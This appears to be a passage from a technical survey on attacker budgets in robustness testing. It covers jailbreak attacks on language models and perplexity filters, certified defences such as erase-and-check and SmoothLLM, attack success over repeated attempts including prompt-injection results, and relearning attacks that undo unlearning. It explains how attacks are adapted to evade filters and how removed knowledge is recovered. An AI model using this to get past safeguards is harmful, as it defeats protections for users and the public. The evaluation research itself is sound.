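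| Attack | Text it aims for | No filter | Published version, filter on | Adapted version, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Anything that works | 89% | Close to 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Anything that works | 28% | Close to 0% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Natural | 22% | Little change | 19% |
| PAIR | Natural | 13% | Little change | 13% |
| BEAST | Natural | 10% | Little change | 10% |

Once adapted to the filter, PRS is far ahead again, and its text is as likely as the filter requires. A tester who switched the filter on without adapting the attacks would wrongly conclude that only fluent attacks remain a threat. Testers can use a constraint to rank attacks only after adapting each attack to it. The clipped L1 attacks on images failed for lack of the same adaptation, since their search ignored the cap.

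PRS's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of models. GCG's lead over the fluent attacks is less secure. It beats AutoDAN on six of the ten models and loses on the other four, so a different selection of models could reverse their order. All ten models are also small, with at most 13 billion weights, so we can't infer from these percentages how large current models would do.

A stricter threshold offers more protection but blocks more ordinary users. In a test with 50 requests, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 when the filter let through only 95% of natural text. The filter is meant to reject odd wording, not harmful content, yet even the lenient threshold rejected 29.0% of the German translations of the harmful requests and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, compared with 0.3% of the requests in English. Boreiko and colleagues consider the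 filter's performance across languages good on average, but it might still block many ordinary requests in German.

The word-pair model can also show which word pairs an attack relies on, which average perplexity alone would not reveal. On the same Llama 2 model, the published version of PRS used many pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens, while the adapted version mostly used common ones. On Llama 3.1, even the published version used fairly common pairs, perhaps because training had already made that model resistant to gibberish.

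### Counting computation

Boreiko and colleagues also counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to produce each jailbreak. This makes attacks comparable even if they ran on different hardware. They used it to compare their filter with one that takes perplexity from the attacked model itself, running PRS on Llama 2 with 50 requests:

| Filter | Attack success | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
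| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Word pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The model's own perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two filters stopped the same number of attacks, but getting past the one based on the model's own perplexity took more than four times as much computing. If the test had allowed only 10¹⁷ operations, that filter would have looked much stronger. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness, and they agree with the researchers who object to limiting an attacker's computing power.

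An operation count leaves out the human work behind an attack, the access it needs, and how often the result can be reused. One person can run a long search and publish the prompt, which others can then copy with almost no effort, as with the printed toaster sticker.

### Proofs against added tokens

Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for token budgets with a method called erase-and-check. In this method, a filter placed in front of the language model labels texts as harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

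If the filter labels a request P as harmful and an attacker adds up to d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the method rejects the prompt whatever the added tokens are. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose. On its own, DistilBERT labelled every harmful prompt safe after an attack added 20 tokens.

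The guarantee becomes expensive if the attacker can put tokens anywhere, because the method has to try every set of deletions. For a submitted prompt of 20 tokens, this is how many versions it must check:

| Where up to 6 tokens may be added | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block, anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

With DistilBERT, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for one block of up to 30 tokens. Checking more versions of a prompt also causes more false alarms. For example, "How do I kill a stuck process?" is harmless, but deleting the end leaves "How do I kill", which a filter might flag. In the tests, about 97% or 98% of safe prompts still passed when the method erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

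The guarantee for P doesn't extend to a reworded version, because the proof requires P itself to be among the shortened texts, and deleting tokens from a paraphrase or translation doesn't restore the original wording. The new wording is a different P, which the certificate covers only if the filter detects it without any deletions. The 100% for DistilBERT may overstate how well it detects new wordings, since its training and test requests came from the same collection.

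*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives a different kind of guarantee. The method makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. This exploits the fact that gibberish suffixes often stop working after a few characters change.

The proof assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Let α be the probability that this happens in one copy. The defence then succeeds with probability

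$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, ten of those changes fall in the suffix. If k is 8, meaning that at least eight suffix characters must change for the attack to fail, it fails in 86% of copies, and a vote over ten copies stops it about 99.9% of the time.

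Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that success declines gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly swapped characters, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success}(k)=0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This gives 4.4% after six changed characters and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, which multiplies the lower limit on α by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the vote in the example still stops the attack at least 99.6% of the time.

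This is more realistic, but an average over many suffixes can mislead. If one suffix in twenty survived almost any change and the rest survived none, the average would also be about 5%, yet the vote would nearly always fail for that one suffix. An ordinary image certificate holds for every change within the budget, but this guarantee also depends on how fragile the attack is, so an attacker can escape it by finding a sturdier suffix. A paraphrased request has no suffix, and a few typos rarely change its meaning. Robey and colleagues report that the defence also reduces the success of PAIR, which rewrites requests, but their proof doesn't explain that result.

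In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat part of the input as fixed and give an L0 guarantee for the part an attacker can change. They report that their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. A paraphrase is still likely to exceed an L0 limit because it changes most positions.

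### Success after many attempts

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, so a score means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG scored 31% on the same model. The first method had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

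They also sent 160 unaltered requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's success may have come from repetition. A new attack needs to beat repeating the unaltered request the same number of times.

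More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, the same formula gives a false success for 63% of requests after 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each. The judge that looked for refusal phrases counted a success for every request, while the stricter language-model judge counted one for 50% of them. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Both judges had given 0% after a single try, so repetition exposes harmful answers, but for far fewer requests than the first judge counted.

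### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

Requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success against model A, whatever the request, while model B always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest. After one try per request, A looks safer, with a success rate of 1% against B's 5%. After 100 tries, A's rate is 63% and B's is still 5%. Whenever p varies between requests, the average success rate after several tries is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

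This is clear from tests in which attackers tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a published test report) for Claude Opus 5. The last column applies the formula to the single-try rate.

| Model | 1 try | More tries | Measured | If tries were independent with equal p |
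|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Tries can also depend on each other directly. An attacker may learn from each refusal and do better on later tries, or may gain little by repeating variations of a bad idea. In real use, repeated tries also make detection more likely.

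Researchers have looked for a general law relating jailbreak success to the number of attempts, k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses results in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of k. Independent attempts at a single request would make failure fall exponentially, but variation in difficulty across requests can explain the difference. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that jailbreak success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that an apparent change to exponential growth at large k may come from the limited size of the test sets. Extrapolating from a hundred attempts to many thousands is therefore risky.

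### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, reversed when both had the same limit on answers. In the first comparison, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request could use up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64% of requests. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, had one answer and succeeded on 32%. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. The second comparison also limited the rewriting attack to one search instead of five separate ones, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

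The number of attempts can also change which defence looks better. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports attacks on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it operated a computer. With extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts), safeguards lowered the success rate of a single try from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 tries, the rate was 92.9% with safeguards and 85.7% without. The 200-try figures are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios and that the results differed in only one, too few to show that safeguards made things worse. The safer conclusion is that the safeguards' clear benefit against a single try had disappeared by 200 tries.

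The Opus 5 card shows that the unit of counting can have a similar effect. An attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, with thinking and an extra detector switched on for both models. The attacker succeeded on 0.09% of tries against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.18% against Claude Opus 5, but succeeded at least once in five scenarios against Sonnet 5 and in four against Opus 5. The numbers are small, but they fit the example of models A and B. Someone worried about a persistent attacker would look at the number of scenarios rather than the success rate per try, which is the measure for a single attack.

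Few developers publish enough data for such comparisons. In a 2026 survey of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results at several attempt counts, while OpenAI reported a single score, and Google and Meta reported no results for repeated attempts.

### Whether jailbreak research needs a fixed budget

Schwinn and colleagues argue for simple, measurable goals, even if these cover only part of the problem. They criticise research that chases high success rates against commercial models, because nobody else can reproduce the results. They want standard benchmarks and public leaderboards on open models. Image research supports their case, since a shared perturbation budget let researchers tell real progress from weak testing. Boreiko and colleagues hope that their limit on unlikely text will do the same for jailbreaks.

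But they also say that the fixed Lp budgets held back work on other threat models for images. The same could happen with jailbreak tests. A leaderboard that limits attackers to 20 added tokens would reward a defence that breaks fragile suffixes or deletes added text, while an attacker could reword the request instead. Developers can also get good at resisting a fixed set of attacks without resisting new ones. Both system cards warn that benchmarks built on fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

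As with norm budgets for images, failing such a test is more informative than passing it. The 82% success rate of adapted PRS is strong evidence that the tested models are vulnerable, because the limit made the attacker's task harder. A low success rate under the same limit would be weaker evidence of robustness, since an attacker might not face that limit. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries and reporting computation and severity separately. This keeps the test repeatable without assuming that all attackers have the same budget, but the test still needs a stable set of requests and attacks.

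Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 figures because its newer models scored at or near the best possible result. It now uses a different set of attacks, which separates current models better but gives results that can't be compared directly with the old ones. The fall from 63% after 100 tries for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% after 15 tries for Opus 5 therefore reflects a better model, fewer tries and a different test.

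## Relearning steps in tests of unlearning

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as the text of a novel or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Further training is a serious threat to unlearning, because someone who has downloaded the model's weights can train it instead of searching for a prompt that brings the knowledge out. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, in which they train the unlearned model a little more and check whether the knowledge comes back. Papers often give the budget for this extra training as a number of steps.

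In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The forget set is the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is the knowledge to keep. Two common benchmarks are TOFU and WMDP. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some. WMDP has multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber threats, which models can answer from ordinary pretraining.

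Relearning tests replace premise 1 with the assumption that the extra training is too brief to teach the knowledge from scratch. If the training is long enough to do so, a right answer after the attack may be something the model has only just learned.

A limit on relearning steps is incomplete without the batch size and the number of examples, which also determine how often the model sees each example. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained for 64 steps on 40 forgotten examples in batches of four, so the model saw each example about six times. With batches of 32, it would have seen each one about 51 times in the same number of steps.

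### How far 64 steps can move the weights

The learning rate matters at least as much as the batch size, and for the most common optimizer its effect can be put in terms of a norm. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it updates a weight θ by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

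Here η is the learning rate, and the hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is 1 or −1, so the weight moves by exactly η however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the fraction is close to zero. A sudden large gradient can push it above 1, but with Adam's usual settings and a fresh start, it can't exceed about 1.8 in the first 64 steps (or about 7 in a longer run). After T steps, no weight has moved further than

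$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_\infty\le c\,\eta\,T$$

where c is that small constant. The attacker therefore stays within an Linf ball around the unlearned weights, with a radius of roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. For 64 steps, this is 0.00064 at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.0064 at 10⁻⁴. Two papers could both report robustness to 64 steps when one attacker had ten times the reach of the other.

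This rough bound ignores weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step in AdamW, the version of Adam that most of these tests use. Real training stays well inside the ball because gradients change direction. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such bound because its steps are proportional to the gradient.

The radius can still be compared with how far unlearning moved the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance in L2 for several methods on a model with about a billion weights. RMU moved the weights by 0.77, and a pruning method moved them by 121. If a billion weights each move by 0.00064, the L2 distance is about 20, which is far more than RMU's change and far less than the pruning method's. Pruning sets weights to zero, and an attacker using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would need about 2,000 steps in a constant direction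 to restore a weight that was originally 0.02.

### How the attacker's data and settings change the ranking

Chen and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned part of TOFU by training them for one pass over the retain set, the forget set or both. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 if the model completes a forgotten answer without help and close to 0 if it needs to see nearly the whole answer first. These are the results after each attack for five existing methods on a model with 3 billion weights, averaged over three sizes of forget set:

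| Method | How it unlearns | Retain set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Trains the model to avoid forgotten answers | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | Misdirects internal activations on forgotten text | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Selective pruning | Removes neurons more active on forgotten text | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.443 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the error on forgotten answers | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
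| GradDiff | Does the same while training on retained data | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |

RMU ranks second when the attacker has only retained data, first when the attacker has only forgotten data, and last when the attacker has both. On a smaller model with a billion weights, it ranks last under all three attacks, so whether the ranking reverses also depends on the model.

The three attacks differ in number of steps as well as data. At the largest forget-set size, the forget set has 400 examples and the retain set has 3,600, so one pass over both takes ten times as many steps as one pass over the forget set. The number of steps alone can't explain RMU's collapse, though, because a pass over the retain set takes nearly as many steps and recovered little.

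Changing only the learning rate also changes how the methods rank. In this test, the 1-billion-weight model had unlearned 400 examples, and the attacker trained on both sets for one pass with AdamW. FRP (forget-retain pruning), Chen and colleagues' method, removes weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. The last column shows a control model that was never trained on the forgotten examples.

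| Learning rate | RMU | NPO | FRP | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.103 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.109 |

At the lowest rate, RMU looks like the most robust of the three methods. Doubling the rate makes it by far the least robust, and at the highest rate the three are almost tied. Chen and colleagues exclude any setting in which every method recovers by less than 0.10, because an attack that recovers nothing can't separate good unlearning from bad. This is sensible, but a tester who had tried only the lowest rate could not have known that RMU would fail at twice that rate.

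The attack on RMU did much worse at 10⁻⁴ than at 10⁻⁵, even though larger steps can move the weights further. The large steps damaged the model, lowering its score for general usefulness from 0.581 to 0.445. Some uncapped L1 attacks on images also did worse than capped ones, even though they could choose from a larger set of perturbations.

Chen and colleagues also compared five optimizer settings at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and concluded that three of them failed as attacks. SGD recovered almost nothing, with or without momentum, and Adafactor wrecked the model. AdamW also failed at this rate by their own 0.10 rule. Only Adagrad worked, raising RMU's extraction strength to 0.597. These results don't show that a model is safe against SGD, because SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than Adam.

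### Whether moving the weights further protects them

If an attacker can move each weight only a short way, a developer might protect a model by moving its weights too far from the originals for the attacker to return them. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Dormant to Deleted* that unlearned models resist relearning better when they are further from the original in weight space. *Distance Is Not Enough* is a reply to this proposal.

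Moving a model far from its original weights doesn't guarantee that it will resist relearning, because an attacker can use any weights that produce the forgotten answers, and some may be close to the unlearned model's. On the 3-billion-weight model, selective pruning moved the weights by 192 and NPO by only 1.5, but all three attacks recovered more from the pruned model. A change can also move the weights far while removing almost no knowledge. After Chen and colleagues moved a 14-billion-weight model by 404 with random noise, it still answered 56.2% of the WMDP cyber questions correctly, compared with 58.3% before, so there was almost nothing for an attacker to recover.

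They propose a measure that takes account of which weights moved. Let xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ be the average activity of input channel j on forgotten and retained text. For a weight W_ij that multiplies channel j, and with D as the list of squared changes that unlearning made, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}},\qquad \mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

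A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for forgotten text but not for retained text. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input channel, so if the channel is inactive on retained text, training on that text can't move the weight back. Adam weakens this argument because it divides by the gradient's usual size, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step if it is steady. The argument is also weaker when the attacker can train on the forgotten text, which activates those channels.

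FRAG nevertheless predicted robustness much better than L2 distance did, even when the attacker had both sets. Over 30 unlearned models, FRAG's rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, since higher values should go with less recovery. FRAG was built on the same idea as FRP, which could have inflated its correlation, but without the FRP models the correlation was still −0.74, while the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10.

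Much of this success comes from distinguishing pruned models from the rest. Selective pruning and FRP have average scores of 0.39 or more, while methods that change every weight slightly score between 0.000 and 0.007. Within the second group, FRAG does badly on RMU, which has the highest average score on both model sizes but relearns the most when the attacker has both sets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure distinguishes such methods only coarsely.

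Comparing two pruning methods at almost the same distance gives better evidence that the location of the changes matters. With the weights moved by about 120, the attack raised extraction strength by 0.144 after selective pruning and by 0.049 after FRP. The FRP model was less useful to begin with (0.366 compared with 0.499), so part of its advantage may come from heavier damage. But in a separate comparison at similar levels of usefulness, relearning restored 1.9 to 4.9 times less of the unlearned material after FRP than after RMU.

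### An attack that takes no steps

A limit on steps also misses an attacker who changes a few weights by a large amount. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes, such as one person's face. One pass of training on a few forgotten pictures mostly failed to bring the class back. But the networks still grouped pictures of the forgotten class together internally, and only the last layer had stopped using that grouping.

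Their attack runs a few pictures of the forgotten class through the network and averages the resulting features into a prototype p. It then replaces the last layer's weights w for that class with a blend:

$$w^{\star}=\alpha\,\frac{p}{\|p\|}+(1-\alpha)\,w$$

The attack treats the class's offset in the same way and sets α so that accuracy on the other classes falls by no more than one percentage point. The attack restored the forgotten classes across a range of unlearning methods, sometimes with only one picture. It uses no gradients or training steps, so a model could be robust to any number of steps in the usual test and still fail against this attack.

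Brief training with Adam changes many weights slightly, while the prototype attack rewrites one row of one layer. Linf attacks and pixel attacks on images differ in a similar way. To cover both kinds of weight change, a tester has to specify which weights may change and by how much, as well as how long the training lasts.

### One budget or a curve

Two protocols from 2026 set the budget differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the same budget for every model. The attacker trains on 50 forgotten documents for five passes, four documents at a time, for a total of about 63 steps. It uses AdamW with a learning rate that starts near 10⁻⁵ and falls steadily to zero, which roughly halves the bound on how far a weight can move compared with a constant rate. The training changes only adapters, small matrices added to the model's layers, so the bound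 applies to their weights.

Ataee and Triantafillou say that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and they claim only to rank the models at this budget by how much accuracy the attack regains. The table lists the five methods that changed an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model without ruining it, tested on WMDP's biology questions. The model answered 69.8% of these questions correctly before unlearning. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

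| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 41.8 | 97% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 36.5 | 99% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 19.5 | 99% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 16.5 | 98% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 100% |

DPO had removed so little that it had little to relearn, which is the only reason it seems to resist relearning seven times as well as Adaptive RMU. All five models regained nearly everything they had lost, so the ordering on these questions reflects how much each method suppressed. Finding out which method resists relearning longer would require a weaker attack. Models that had unlearned nothing also regained nothing, as did some models that unlearning had ruined. Ataee and Triantafillou point out both cases and use a separate measure of internal change to distinguish them.

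Even a meaningful ordering might not hold for a different attacker. The TRIAGE attacker has only forgotten documents. On Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-weight model, RMU would rank first against that kind of attacker and last against one with both sets. Claiming only an ordering avoids overstating how robust any model is, but the ordering still depends on the budget.

Tang and Khanna report a curve instead. They test each model after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, recording the probability p that it gives to the forgotten answers. They then rescale the result by how much there was to recover:

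$$y_t=\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{original}}-p_0}$$

A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, so a model no longer looks robust just because it forgot little, as it could in the table above. SimNPO, for example, regained 53% of the lost probability within 32 steps.

Methods are compared by the average height of the curve, with each gap between tests weighted equally, so the first step counts as much as the last 32. Suppose model A recovers halfway after one step and then stops, while model B recovers nothing for 32 steps and everything by step 64. A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.07, where lower is better. B therefore looks far more robust, even though an attacker who can run 64 steps recovers everything from B and only half from A. The score is useful to someone concerned about very short attacks, but anyone else needs to look at the curve itself.

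Tang and Khanna used the score to test CLReg, a training term that pushes the model's internal representation of forgotten text away from that of retained text. Adding CLReg lowered SimNPO's average score over three training runs from 0.33 to 0.23 and GradDiff's from 0.38 to 0.13, but raised NPO's slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08. They conclude that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. The curves vary the number of steps but keep the learning rate, optimizer and data fixed, so they don't show whether the improvement would hold at another learning rate or if the attacker also had retained data.

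*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) also sums over the attack, but it counts every step equally. After each step, it measures how far the model's error on the forget set is above the lowest possible error, then adds up these gaps, so a higher score means slower relearning. Earlier work timed relearning in seconds, which depends on the hardware. The new score depends on the training algorithm, as Tran and Woo acknowledge. It also isn't rescaled, so if two models relearn at the same pace, the one that starts with the higher error gets the better score. A badly damaged model could therefore look well protected.

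### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on just five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. Five retained examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about other material, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU did well against retained data in Chen and colleagues' TOFU test, which used a different model and a different kind of knowledge, but this result shows that it doesn't always do so.

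Feng and colleagues warn that other tests are harder to interpret. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model couldn't have known anything about these people, so the questions must share patterns that help it guess. In a relearning test, the same improvement would look like the return of hidden knowledge.

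The remedy is a control. The tester runs the same attack on a model that never saw the forgotten data, and any improvement there comes from the attack itself. Chen and colleagues include such a model, and its scores show when an attack begins to teach. These are extraction strengths for the 1-billion-weight model after training on both sets at 10⁻⁵:

| Passes over the data | RMU | NPO | FRP | Control |
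|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

After one pass, the control has barely moved from its starting score of 0.060, so the RMU model's 0.461 is almost entirely old knowledge. After ten passes, the control has reached 0.365, so a large part of the other models' scores could be new learning. Comparing how many passes each model needs to reach 0.365 is fairer than subtracting the control's score, because a model with traces of the old knowledge may also learn faster. The RMU model exceeds 0.365 within one pass, the NPO model within five and the FRP model between five and ten, while the control needs ten to reach it. By this measure, FRP removed the most old knowledge but still left some traces.

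A control of this kind is hard to create for WMDP, because its answers come from pretraining and retraining a large model without them would take a lot of compute. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers instead state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add. Their example is an earlier attack that used a 100-token prompt. Such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, and the answers that the attacked model got right amount to about 1,430 bits, so the prompt had room for the answers. But it would be surprising if it contained them, since it was found with fewer than ten sample questions. Feng and colleagues did find, however, that a prompt optimised on a model overfitted to the test could raise another model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

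Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored on their most likely answer letter, A to D. Recovery was weaker when scoring compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when they were in the same format as the data used for unlearning. An attack can therefore fail because its examples are in the wrong format, and the developer may mistake this for successful removal.

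### Longer attacks and filtered data

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model so that the attacks would fail. This is adversarial training with changes to the weights instead of the inputs. They initially reported that the safeguards survived thousands of fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that modest changes to the attacker's training settings could break the safeguards, so the original tests had covered only a narrow range of attacks despite their many steps.

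A more expensive approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biological threat material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They also come close to the control that WMDP otherwise lacks, because they show how hard it is to teach this material to a model that has seen little of it.

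The TRIAGE attack passes through 250 documents in total, or at most 128,000 tokens if each document is cut off at 512 tokens, the limit used when the models unlearned the biology material. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack had about 160 times as many steps but more than 2,000 times as much text, so comparing only the step counts would greatly understate the difference. However, O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, a limit of filtering that no amount of fine-tuning would reveal.

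## Whether any budget follows what an attack costs

Premise 3 is that the budget covers the changes attackers could realistically make. Making the budget enormous to satisfy this premise would usually break premise 1. The alternative is a budget that excludes only the changes that attackers lack the money, time, skill or access to make, or that are too risky for them.

Let C(b, m) be the cost of an attack that uses method m and a budget of size b. The budget follows cost if three conditions hold:

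- A larger budget costs more, so C(b, m) rises with b.
- Equal budgets cost about the same, so C(b, m) hardly depends on m.
- The scale holds as tools improve. Every attack may get cheaper, but a budget that costs ten times as much as another today should still cost about ten times as much next year.

| Budget | Larger costs more? | Equal budgets cost the same? | Scale holds over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
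| Pixel norms | No. A program writes a large change as easily as a small one | No. A printed sticker and an exact change to a file need different access | No. A published sticker makes some large changes almost free |
| Edit distance | Only if a person types each edit | No. Pasting in a greeting is easier than finding one damaging letter | No. Programs now find the damaging letter |
| Perplexity | No. Ordinary English is cheap to write | No. Fluency is easy for a person and expensive for a token search | No. Language models now write fluent text cheaply |
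| Computation | Yes | Partly. It leaves out human work | Partly. It survives cheaper processors but not published results |
| Attempts | Usually. Each one takes time and risks a ban | No. A script's guess counts the same as an expert's | Partly. Automation makes attempts cheap unless the service limits them |
| Training steps | Yes, if other settings stay fixed | No. Batch size, model size and data all affect the cost of a step | Partly. It survives cheaper processors but not attacks that need no training |

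Under pixel norms, a larger change can take an attacker less effort than a smaller one. Writing a change of 64/255 into an image file is no harder than writing one of 8/255, and an attacker who can use the larger change usually needs less searching to find one that works.

Of the budgets in the table, computation follows an attack's cost most closely, because someone has to pay for every operation. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) finds that trying more candidate changes at each step of an attack helps only up to a point. Doubling the computation in a test may therefore double what the attacker pays without making the test much harder to pass.

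### What attackers need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what their input has to achieve, and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

| The input must | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | No compelling example found |
| Keep the content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Look like a genuine input | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
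| Carry a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Meet no particular requirement | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found none. A subtle change can still help an attacker, because the attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer before anyone notices. But if the subtle change fails, the attacker can try a more obvious one.

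A few researchers searched for examples in 2018, and they describe their scenarios as rough sketches. Their search is reasonable evidence that such cases are uncommon, but it can't rule them out.

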